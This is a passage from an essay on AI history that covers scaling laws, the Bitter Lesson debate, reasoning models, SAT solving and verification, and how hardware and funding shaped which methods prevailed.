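Gopher had far too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss slightly, but its extra training text lowered the loss by more. The two models' total losses differ by just over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

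The floor also explains why the 2020 exponent was so small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports that the loss above the floor falls with computation C as C^−0.178, so ten times the computation removes about a third of it. If a model has a loss of 2.2 and the floor is 1.8, ten times the computation reduces the loss above the floor from 0.40 to 0.27, but the total loss by only 6%. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula without a floor, which made progress look slower than it was.

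Researchers disagree about why the 2020 advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the small size of the earlier models and a training schedule that did not adjust to the length of the run. Pearce and Song also blamed small models, but in combination with Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and found that the best size grew with training compute C as C^0.49 if they counted every weight, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' result, and as C^0.74 if they left the embeddings out, close to Kaplan and colleagues' result. Changing the schedule made little difference.

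*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned some of the fitted constants but noted that other groups had replicated the rule of equal growth. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often train smaller models on well over 20 tokens per weight because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The correction also showed that scaling would need far more text than the 2020 advice had implied. Under that advice, using a hundred times the computation required about 3.5 times as much text. Under the 2022 rule it requires ten times as much, and the supply of good text is limited.

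### "The Bitter Lesson"

Ten months before the first of these scaling laws, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a similar conclusion from history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The argument rests on an observation about time. Within one research project the available computation hardly changes, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge to it. Over a slightly longer period computation becomes much cheaper, and a method that can use it overtakes the method that relied on knowledge. Sutton described a recurring pattern:

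1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress stalls, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named search and learning as the two techniques that seem to scale without limit. His opening example is Deep Blue, which relied little on learning and dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. He was arguing against hand-written knowledge in any kind of program, not simply for neural networks over symbolic methods, since search had been central to symbolic AI from the beginning. His argument applies to MYCIN and Cyc, but also to the statistical vision systems of 2012, which used hand-designed image features.

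Sutton's examples don't all support his argument equally well. DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s supports his claim about search better than his claim about learning. He presents it as a contest that statistical methods won against human knowledge, but Harpy, the most successful entrant, combined search with hand-written knowledge, and hidden Markov models took over only later. Search also has steeply diminishing returns because of the combinatorial explosion.

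The essay gives little sense of how long the long run is. XCON relied on built-in knowledge and was worth its cost for years, and no learning method of the time could have replaced it. Someone who needs a problem solved this year may be right to write rules. Researchers in an applied field can therefore benefit from hand-written knowledge for a decade and still abandon it later.

### What people still build in

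The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning had succeeded because of human design. Convolutional networks, Sutton's own example from vision, have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, as Sutton had conceded in passing. This assumption lets AlexNet's first layer apply the same filters at about 3,000 positions, so it needs only about 35,000 weights. With separate weights for each position, that layer alone would need more than 100 million, which is more than the whole network has.

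Brooks also thought that the human work had moved to choosing the network design and training method, and to putting knowledge into the labels of huge datasets. To show what networks lacked, Brooks cited one that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but a network has to learn how the colour of a pixel relates to the colour of an object, and tens of millions of training pictures had not been enough. Brooks concluded that a fair comparison of solutions has to include everything each one requires, including human ingenuity, money and electricity.

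In 2020 Google researchers cut photographs into square patches and gave them to a transformer that had almost nothing about the geometry of images built in. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when they trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone, but as well or better when they first trained it on about 300 million pictures. Sutton was right that a network can learn what people had built in, but as Brooks argued, it needs much more training to do so.

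Transformers contain human design as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened with scale because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. By contrast, most refinements to the transformer since 2017 each saved less than half the computation, and the saving was about the same at every scale.

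Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much more efficient training had become by 2023. Of the 3,360-fold improvement they could account for, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the 2022 correction a factor of 3.7. These figures are long extrapolations, because the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million weights. But they suggest that how much deep learning could gain from scale depended heavily on one human invention, the transformer, although LSTMs also improved with scale, more slowly.

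This evidence partly supports both Brooks and Sutton. People did the designing, as Brooks insisted, but the most valuable design let a network make better use of extra computation, which is the kind of design Sutton recommended. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, contains no facts about grammar or medicine, and it also works on images and sound. MYCIN's rule 37, by contrast, is useful only for identifying bacteria. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

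Brooks pointed out that computation on a single chip was growing more slowly and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. These worries about cost have turned out partly right, but companies kept spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Computation kept growing because companies bought more and better chips, so deep learning depended on their budgets. It also depended on hardware that happened to suit it, an accident that the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

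### Reinforcement learning and the "age of research"

Until 2024 developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. (The speech researchers of 2009 used the same word for building up a network layer by layer.) In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the result, and training makes the steps behind good results more likely. Developers can then put more computation into this training and into longer reasoning each time someone uses the model.

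Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, discussed scaling with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, though he treated the dates as approximate. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. Adding data and computation to a known recipe was sure to produce something, while research might produce nothing. But he said that the data for pretraining would run out, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

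Sutskever regarded reinforcement learning as a new but inefficient kind of scaling. The model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, so it learns little for the computation it uses. He had also heard from posts on Twitter that companies already used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, easy gains are ending, according to an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord reported in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). When reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computation, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%, but when it takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

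Sutskever had a commercial interest in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less computing power than the largest laboratories and competes by having better ideas. Still, his claim was milder than the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2022 warning that deep learning was hitting a wall, since Sutskever expected progress to continue by other means.

Progress continued and sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one number. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153 a week before the interview appeared. A year later, Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, showed a record of 174. Epoch AI calculated that the record had risen by about 6 points a year with models that did not reason at length, and by 14 points a year from September 2024 with models that did. The 21-point rise in twelve months was well above even the faster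 trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise found a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four measures but warned that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation at the time of use all arrived within a few months of one another. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so models can get extensive practice. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though Epoch had little earlier data to compare it with.

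Benchmark scores can also overstate what models can do. Sutskever suspected that researchers pick reinforcement-learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models did better on tests than in ordinary work. But people have also begun to rely on the models for research. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

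### Headroom known in advance and headroom seen afterwards

Deep learning's room to improve can explain why researchers chose it only if they had reason to expect further improvement at the time. This record shows that improvement in hindsight, so it isn't enough on its own to support the impact-area argument.

In 2012, deep learning researchers knew little about how scale affected performance. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their experiments suggested AlexNet would improve with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. They were right, but they were extrapolating from a few experiments, and AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest was what won over other vision researchers. Language researchers had found power laws linking performance to the amount of data as early as 2001, but few people planned their work around them.

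After 2020, companies could use measured curves to predict how much scaling up would reduce a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Hoffmann and colleagues showed how useful such curves were when they fitted formulas to models with at most about 16 billion weights and correctly predicted that a 70-billion-weight model would beat Gopher, a much larger model. Their paper also showed that the 2020 work was right that scaling up would improve models but wrong about how to do it, so companies that had followed its advice had wasted much of their computation on oversized models. The formulas predicted loss, but nobody had a formula for which abilities would emerge as loss fell.

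With Cyc, by comparison, Lenat accurately forecast the effort required, but nobody had measured how a small version's performance improved as it grew, so there was no curve to extrapolate.

Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. Patel said in the interview that pretraining had a relationship almost like a law of physics and that whatever came next had no equally clean one. Developers found out how far reinforcement learning would take them largely by trying it. Estimates of when the acceleration began also differ, and an earlier one by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before o1.

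A trend over time can partly replace a scaling law. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 and extended it. For 12 November the line gave 168, with a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 164 and 174. The record that week was 174, at the top of that range, so the forecast correctly predicted continued progress but somewhat underestimated its speed. However, the line relates scores to dates, not to computation, and companies were multiplying their spending several times over each year as scores rose. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement would remain if spending stopped growing.

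## Which important problems did symbolic methods go on solving?

While learned systems took over speech, translation and vision, symbolic programs kept improving on problems that people can state exactly. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, a problem in logic whose solvers now help to check processors, software and cloud security.

### The satisfiability problem

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, called a clause, joins true-or-false variables or their opposites with "or", as in (a or not b), and holds if at least one of its parts is true. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and either finds values that make all of them hold or proves no such values exist.

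Many practical questions fit this form. For example, engineers who redesign a circuit to make it faster need to know whether it still behaves like the old one. They turn every logic gate in both circuits into clauses. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes (not z or x), (not z or y) and (z or not x or not y). They then give both circuits the same inputs and add the condition that the outputs differ. If the solver finds a solution, it has found an input on which the new circuit's output differs from the old one's. If it proves that no solution exists, the circuits agree on every possible input.

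SAT is hard because of the combinatorial explosion. A problem with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values, so 300 variables allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. By the reasoning of the Lighthill report, SAT solvers should have worked only on toy problems.

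### How conflict-driven clause learning works

Solvers of the 1960s guessed a value, worked out its consequences, and went back to try the other value when they hit a contradiction. GRASP, a solver from 1996, also recorded the reason for each contradiction. Most modern solvers use its method, conflict-driven clause learning:

1. **Decide.** The solver picks a variable that has no value yet and guesses one.
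2. **Propagate.** If all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part has to be true. The solver fills in such forced values until no clause forces any more.
3. **Meet a conflict.** If every part of some clause is false, the guesses so far can't all be right.
4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back to the values that caused it and adds a clause that forbids this combination.
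5. **Jump back.** It undoes its guesses as far as the point where the new clause forces a value, and propagates again.

The solver has a solution if every variable gets a value without a conflict, but there is no solution if a conflict arises that doesn't depend on any guess.

With one guess, the solver can prove that the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c) have no solution, although three variables allow eight combinations. It guesses that a is false. Then (a or b) forces b to be true, while (a or not b) forces b to be false, which is a conflict. The guess about a is the only cause, so the solver learns the clause (a) and jumps back to the start, where the new clause makes a true. Now (not a or c) forces c to be true and (not a or not c) forces c to be false. This conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the four clauses have no solution.

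The learned clause follows logically from the original clauses by resolution. This rule combines a clause containing a variable with one containing its negation, and drops that variable. For example, (a or b) and (a or not b) give (a). In *Boolean Satisfiability*, Malik uses resolution alone to show that the same four clauses cannot all be true.

Jumping back matters more in larger problems. In another of Malik's examples, a solver guesses that x1 is false, x3 is true, x2 is false and x7 is true, in that order, and reaches a conflict. The cause is the combination of x3 true, x7 true and x8 false, where x8 had followed from the guesses about x1 and x3. An older solver would have changed x7 and kept the guess about x2, which had nothing to do with the conflict. A clause-learning solver goes back to just after its guess about x3, drops the guess about x2, and uses the learned clause to set x7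 to false. It keeps the clause so that it won't repeat the mistake in another part of the search.

An experiment by Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, which Fichte (2026) reproduces in *Modern SAT Solving*, measured how much each technique contributes to a SAT solver's performance. A solver with all the main techniques solved 9,068 test instances, and without clause learning it solved 4,837. When choosing which variable to guess next, the full solver favours variables from recent conflicts. With a different rule for this choice, it solved 2,136 fewer instances.

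### From 215 variables to millions

Chaff, a solver that a Princeton group published in 2001, made clause learning fast enough for industry. Solvers spend much of their time looking for clauses that force a value. A clause can't force anything until all but one of its parts are false, so Chaff watches only two parts of each clause and ignores the rest until one of the two becomes false. Malik, who helped design Chaff, reports that it solved a processor-checking problem with a million variables and four million clauses in three hours, after only 1.5 million guesses.

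| When | Problem | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Largest in the first solver competition | 215 |
| 2001 | Chaff's processor check | 1 million |
| 2014 | Largest in the competition's application track | 13.8 million |
| 2026 | Upper range today, according to Fichte | 15–20 million |

The number of variables in a problem is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. A solver that handles a chip design with a million variables can fail on a random problem with a few hundred, because practical problems have regularities that the solver exploits. Researchers don't fully understand which regularities matter, so nobody can be sure in advance that a given problem will be easy.

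Faster computers explain only part of the growth. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on a 2019 computer and new solvers on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
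| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Twenty years of new ideas therefore helped slightly more than twenty years of new hardware. The comparison may understate the benefit of the ideas, because the largest modern problems would not run on the old computer at all. GRASP solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one. Unlike deep learning, GRASP gained almost nothing from more computing power on these problems, and SAT solving advanced mainly because people kept finding better methods.

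SAT researchers have also tested their solvers in regular public competitions since 2002, when only four of the 19 entrants used clause learning. The contests rewarded solvers that could handle problems from industry, and most entrants soon adopted clause learning. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 history of the subject, clause-learning solvers were up to a hundred times as fast as any other approach on bounded model checking, which tests whether a hardware or software design can go wrong within a fixed number of steps.

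Solvers can now also produce evidence that their answers are correct. Anyone can check a solution by putting the values into the clauses, but a report of "no solution" might be the result of a bug. Since the 2010s solvers have written out proofs that a small separate program can check. One such proof settled a question about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². It shows that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue leaves some triple all one colour. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for a person to read, but a computer can check every step.

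Language models have recently begun to write and improve solvers, and nobody has to trust their code because a checker can easily verify each answer. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes solvers that an AI system improved using only the 2024 competition's programs and problems, and that then beat the human-engineered winners on the 2025 problems. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write a separate solver for each of 189 kinds of problem, at an average cost of $37. One of these recognises puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard and counts the rows. A general solver that they built from over a hundred earlier specialised solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. These solvers are still symbolic, even though a neural network wrote their code.

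### Proof instead of testing at Intel and Amazon

Formal verification means proving that a design does what its specification requires for every possible input. Intel had reason to want such proofs after a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit led to a replacement programme in 1994 that cost the company $475 million. Testing can't rule out such flaws, because a single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

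Intel used proof as the main check on the execution cluster of the Core i7, its leading processor in 2009. This cluster carries out the calculations for all of the chip's 2,700 or more basic operations. The engineers relied mainly on symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols that can stand for either 0 or 1, so that one run covers many inputs. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues estimate in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the work took about twenty person-years, with a team roughly as large as testing would have needed. Three bugs in the cluster reached the first chips, the lowest number for any major part of the processor.

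The three bugs also show the limits of proof. The engineers had written an incomplete specification for one operation, had not yet verified the logic behind another, and had correctly proved that the cluster followed a protocol that was wrong. People still had to specify what the chip should do, and they could make mistakes.

Amazon uses solvers on a far larger scale. Customers of its cloud service write rules that set who may read their stored data, and several rules together can have effects that their author didn't intend. Amazon translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to search for a request from a stranger that they would allow. The solvers extend SAT with numbers and text, which is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports that Amazon runs SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day. The access-rule checks alone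 had grown from about a thousand a day to a billion in five years. If a solver doesn't produce an answer in time, Amazon treats the data as public, and an owner who has blocked public access can then lose access too.

### Schedules, plans, chess and facts

**Constraint programming** generalises SAT to variables with many possible values. In Sudoku, each empty cell is a variable, its values are the digits from 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeats in any row, column or box. A timetable has the same form, with trains or exams in place of cells. One program of this kind cut the time to schedule a week of observations on the Hubble Space Telescope from three weeks to about ten minutes. The field is small but active, and it still holds a solver competition every year. *Proceedings of the XCSP3 Competition 2026* (Audemard, Lecoutre and Lonca, 2026) documents the most recent one.

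**Planning** programs look for a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Each action has conditions that must be met before it and effects that follow from it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American armed forces used a planning and scheduling program called DART to organise transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. DARPA, which had paid for DART and was defending its own budget, said the program alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI.

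In **chess**, IBM's Deep Blue used search to beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by features its designers had chosen, such as king safety. Once a chess program finds one reply that shows a move loses the queen, it can skip the other replies to that move. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a program that always looks at the best moves first needs to examine about 2 × 35⁵ positions, or 105 million, to search ten moves deep, instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Real programs order moves imperfectly, so they need to examine more.

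The logician Jeremy Avigad calls Deep Blue's victory a landmark success for symbolic AI in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025). But attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999, so the victory didn't bring researchers back. Symbolic methods also lost their lead in chess in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, beat the best conventional program. AlphaZero still searched through moves, but it scored positions with a neural network instead of hand-written rules.

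**Knowledge graphs** store facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw" and "Warsaw – capital of – Poland". A program that follows both links can answer a question that neither fact answers alone. Google added a knowledge graph to its search engine in 2012, the year of AlexNet, with 500 million entries and more than 3.5 billion facts. Cyc had far fewer statements after nearly four decades, but Google's facts were simple, and most came from existing sources such as Wikipedia and public databases. Unlike Cyc, Google didn't try to write down common-sense knowledge.

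### Why few people call these programs AI

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting a method as AI once it works. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." Scheduling programs that do work once requiring an experienced planner come to be seen as ordinary software, much as rule-based business programs did after the expert-system boom.

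In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Thinking big*, Gene Freuder, a pioneer of constraint programming, said he once thought the field should adopt the motto "constraint programming inside", after Intel's advertisements, because people use its products without realising it. Someone had told him that French railways schedule their locomotives with constraint programming, which shows that even a founder of the field may hear little about its uses.

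People often stop calling programs AI once they are in common use, which makes symbolic AI look less productive than it was. This can't explain why symbolic AI lost ground to learned methods, because the same thing happens to them. Few people think of a spam filter or a machine that reads postcodes as AI. Much of the work on SAT and verification also grew up outside AI. Cook and Levin studied the theory of computation, Chaff's designers presented it at a conference on chip design, and both SAT and verification have their own conferences. Calling all of this work symbolic AI is partly a claim made afterwards, though a reasonable one, since the programs search through explicit symbols by logical rules.

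### What the successes have in common

Most of these problems have exact rules that are already written down, as a bank's lending decisions do. The problem statement also contains everything relevant to the answer. Whether a logical formula is satisfiable, for example, depends only on its clauses, whereas MYCIN failed on cholera because it had no rules about death.

Answers to many of these problems are also quick to check, even when they are hard to find. A planner can confirm that a timetable has no clashes in far less time than it takes to write one. A solver can therefore make wild guesses, as long as its final answer passes the check. Problems involving sound recordings and photographs have none of these properties, and the only way to check a transcript is to have a person listen to the recording.

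Knowledge graphs fit this description badly. Facts go out of date, some are always missing, and checking one may mean looking it up somewhere else. Knowledge graphs succeeded because a missing fact does little harm to a search engine, which can still show its ordinary results. Chess does fit the description, with exact rules, a closed world and an obvious winner, but those same features let AlphaZero learn by playing itself millions of times, so a problem with exact rules can suit both symbolic and learned methods.

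Chip makers, armies and cloud customers, all outside the field, relied on these programs while the field's attention went elsewhere. The claim that symbolic AI stopped producing results in impact areas therefore holds only for perception and language, where symbolic programs fell behind. Avigad, who has spent a career on symbolic methods, names language processing and image processing among the fields that neural networks took over.

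This narrower claim creates a problem for the idea that attention follows results. Verification and scheduling did hold researchers, but mostly in communities that no longer counted as AI. Perhaps researchers respond to results that carry their own field's label. Or perhaps bigger results draw more attention, and far more people want a program that understands speech than one that compares circuits. DART, which came in 1991 just as symbolic AI was losing its lead, fits neither explanation well, because everyone involved called it AI and its customer had an enormous budget. But DART's success did not make the next problem easy. Somebody still had to describe the vehicles, cargo and routes of any new operation in terms the program could use, and each of the other successes needed a similar description of its own.

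## Did merit decide the outcome, or hardware, money and institutions?

Learned systems beat their rivals on shared tests in speech, translation and vision, and researchers moved to them. Hardware or money could explain both the test results and the move. If neural networks happened to suit the computers on sale, or if the richest companies happened to favour them, another approach might have won under other conditions.

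### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most did not take deep networks seriously for about another twenty years. Hooker attributes this delay largely to unsuitable hardware.

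An ordinary processor carries out complicated instructions quickly, but only a few at a time, and its data must pass through a narrow channel to and from memory. A neural network layer that turns 1,000 inputs into 1,000 outputs computes 1,000 weighted sums of 1,000 terms each. This takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Graphics processors have thousands of simple cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Manufacturers developed them for video games and film animation, where a computer repeats one calculation for every point in a picture. In the 2000s researchers found that they could train neural networks on the same chips.

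Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which networks trained up to 70 times as fast on graphics processors as on ordinary ones. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

### Why branching programs gain less

A graphics processor runs its threads, or streams of work, in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) explain in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* why this makes logic hard to run efficiently. Suppose 32 threads each check one clause of a SAT problem, and half of them find that their clause forces a value. The processor runs the next steps for those 16 while the other 16 wait, and then does the reverse, so it works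 at half its capacity. Each forced value also determines which clauses the solver must check next. These are scattered through memory, so the threads spend much of their time waiting for data.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured how fully the two kinds of work use the hardware.

| Measure | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
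| Data already in the fastest shared memory | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Branches at which a whole group of threads goes the same way | 98.0% | 58.1% |

Wan and colleagues were proposing their own chip for logical and probabilistic reasoning, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in graphics processors. But SAT researchers have also had trouble with graphics processors. *A Study of Parallel Continuous Local Search* (2026) describes SAT methods for them as still uncompetitive with the best sequential solvers. *GaloisSAT* (2026) mentions a partial exception, a method that turns the clauses into a matrix multiplication and runs about twice as fast as a leading solver. However, that method can't prove that a problem has no solution.

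Nadel and colleagues avoided part of the problem with a different design. Earlier programs had mostly split a single solver's propagation among many threads, and none had beaten the standard method on an ordinary processor. The new program runs up to about 100,000 separate attempts at once. For each clause, an attempt keeps only a count of the parts that could still be true and the sum of those parts' index numbers. If a clause has parts numbered 2, 9 and 12, the count starts at 3 and the sum at 23. When part 9 becomes false, the count falls to 2 and the sum to 14. When part 2 becomes false, they fall to 1 and 12. A count of 1 means that the last part must be true, and the sum gives that part's number. The threads all do the same subtraction without searching through the clause.

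On several sets of circuit problems, this program produced random solutions, which engineers use to test chip designs, 83 to 1,571 times as fast as a conventional program. To get this speed, Nadel and colleagues gave up clause learning. The program discards any attempt that ends in a conflict, so it doesn't replace a full solver. Better design can therefore reduce the mismatch between logic and graphics processors, but so far not for the hardest work.

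### What the hardware can explain

Graphics processors came too late to cause symbolic AI's first decline, which happened even though the hardware and software of the time favoured symbolic AI. Hooker points out that designers of special machines in the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation computers, built them with Lisp and Prolog in mind. AI students had to master one or both languages. People who built neural networks had no convenient language until the early 1990s and mostly used lower-level ones. Better machines would not have helped XCON's maintainers or Cyc's staff much, because writing and checking rules took people's time rather than computing time.

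Hooker's account better fits the second change, when deep learning overtook other statistical methods, and helps explain why this happened around 2012 and not in 1990. But suitable hardware was not enough for a method to win. Support vector machines still lost to deep learning, although they also rely on matrix arithmetic and were running on graphics processors by 2008. The hardware also put some neural networks at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, designed to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors.

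Luck mattered less as time went on. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, and that the ruling paradigm influences which tools people develop. Companies began to design chips for matrix multiplication once they had profitable uses for neural networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and makers recover the cost only if the chip stays in use for more than three years. They therefore prefer methods that already have customers. Neural networks were lucky that the games industry had built the right chips, but the specialised chips of the past decade are a result of their success and make it more expensive to try anything else.

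Hooker separates an idea's merit from its fit with the hardware, but the two are inseparable for a buyer. A company that wants to transcribe telephone calls needs a method that runs on existing machines at a price it can afford, so speed on cheap chips is part of the method's merit. The distinction matters more to someone deciding which unproven ideas to support.

### Companies, data and computing power

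Companies with large stores of data and many computers may have steered research towards methods that need both. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in 1.84 million arXiv articles published up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used a program to sort their vocabulary into several hundred topics, and measured how diverse the mix was. One of their measures sums the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means a more concentrated field. Four topics with 25% each give 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Other measures also account for how different the topics are from one another.

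Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though 60% of AI papers had appeared after 2018. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones, were more influential, and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. Topics connected with symbolic techniques lost share.

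These findings are consistent with the idea that companies narrowed the field, but they don't establish it. Companies may have drawn researchers into deep learning, or they may have hired people who were already working on it. The study's dates also limit what it can show about symbolic AI, because 94% of the papers appeared after 2012, when symbolic methods had been in the minority for about twenty years.

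Klinger and colleagues were more worried about the future, and warned of lock-in, where a flawed design gets an early lead and becomes too expensive to replace. Their examples include nuclear power, where early military demand established a type of reactor less suited to civilian use. Each researcher has good reason to join the leading approach, even if the field would benefit if some people worked on alternatives. Work (2016) interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, and one compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer in a toolbox "and then hitting everything with it".

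The gap in computing power between industry and academia has kept growing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of 650 notable models, found that company-only teams trained about 81% of the large-scale models of 2022. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. The United Nations University puts industry's share for 2025 at over 90%.

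Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Access to hardware varies widely. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic AI researchers about their equipment, a professor at an American liberal arts college had four graphics cards in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share about 10,000 high-end processors.

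If computing power alone steered research, academics' shortage of it should have helped symbolic AI. A professor with four graphics processors can't train a leading language model but can write a solver, which mostly runs on ordinary processors. Yet symbolic work made up only a small share of the papers at the AAAI conference in January 2026. Grants may explain part of this. In the 2025 financial year the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of university research, made about 20% fewer new awards, and applicants' success rate fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer suspect that academics who need grants for promotion choose topics they can get funded over topics they consider more important.

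Money is a poor predictor of who won in the earlier history. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding that DARPA (then called ARPA) and the US Air Force granted from 1964 to 1974. During the lean years after 1995, the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had a single institutional backer, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Large companies supplied the data and computers the group later used to prove its case, but most of their spending on neural networks came after they saw results.

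### A new referee

Cardon and colleagues argue that the field changed through a controversy in which neural-network researchers redefined what an intelligent machine was, not simply because one scientific model proved more valid than the other. They describe every such machine as having a world (the data it receives), a calculator (the program) and a target (the goal). In early symbolic AI, programmers supplied all three. They wrote programs that reasoned about simplified worlds of blocks or chess pieces, and they set the rules for what counted as a solution. Builders of expert systems had specialists supply the world instead. Deep learning researchers feed in pixels, sounds or letters with as little human structure as possible, and labelled examples set the target.

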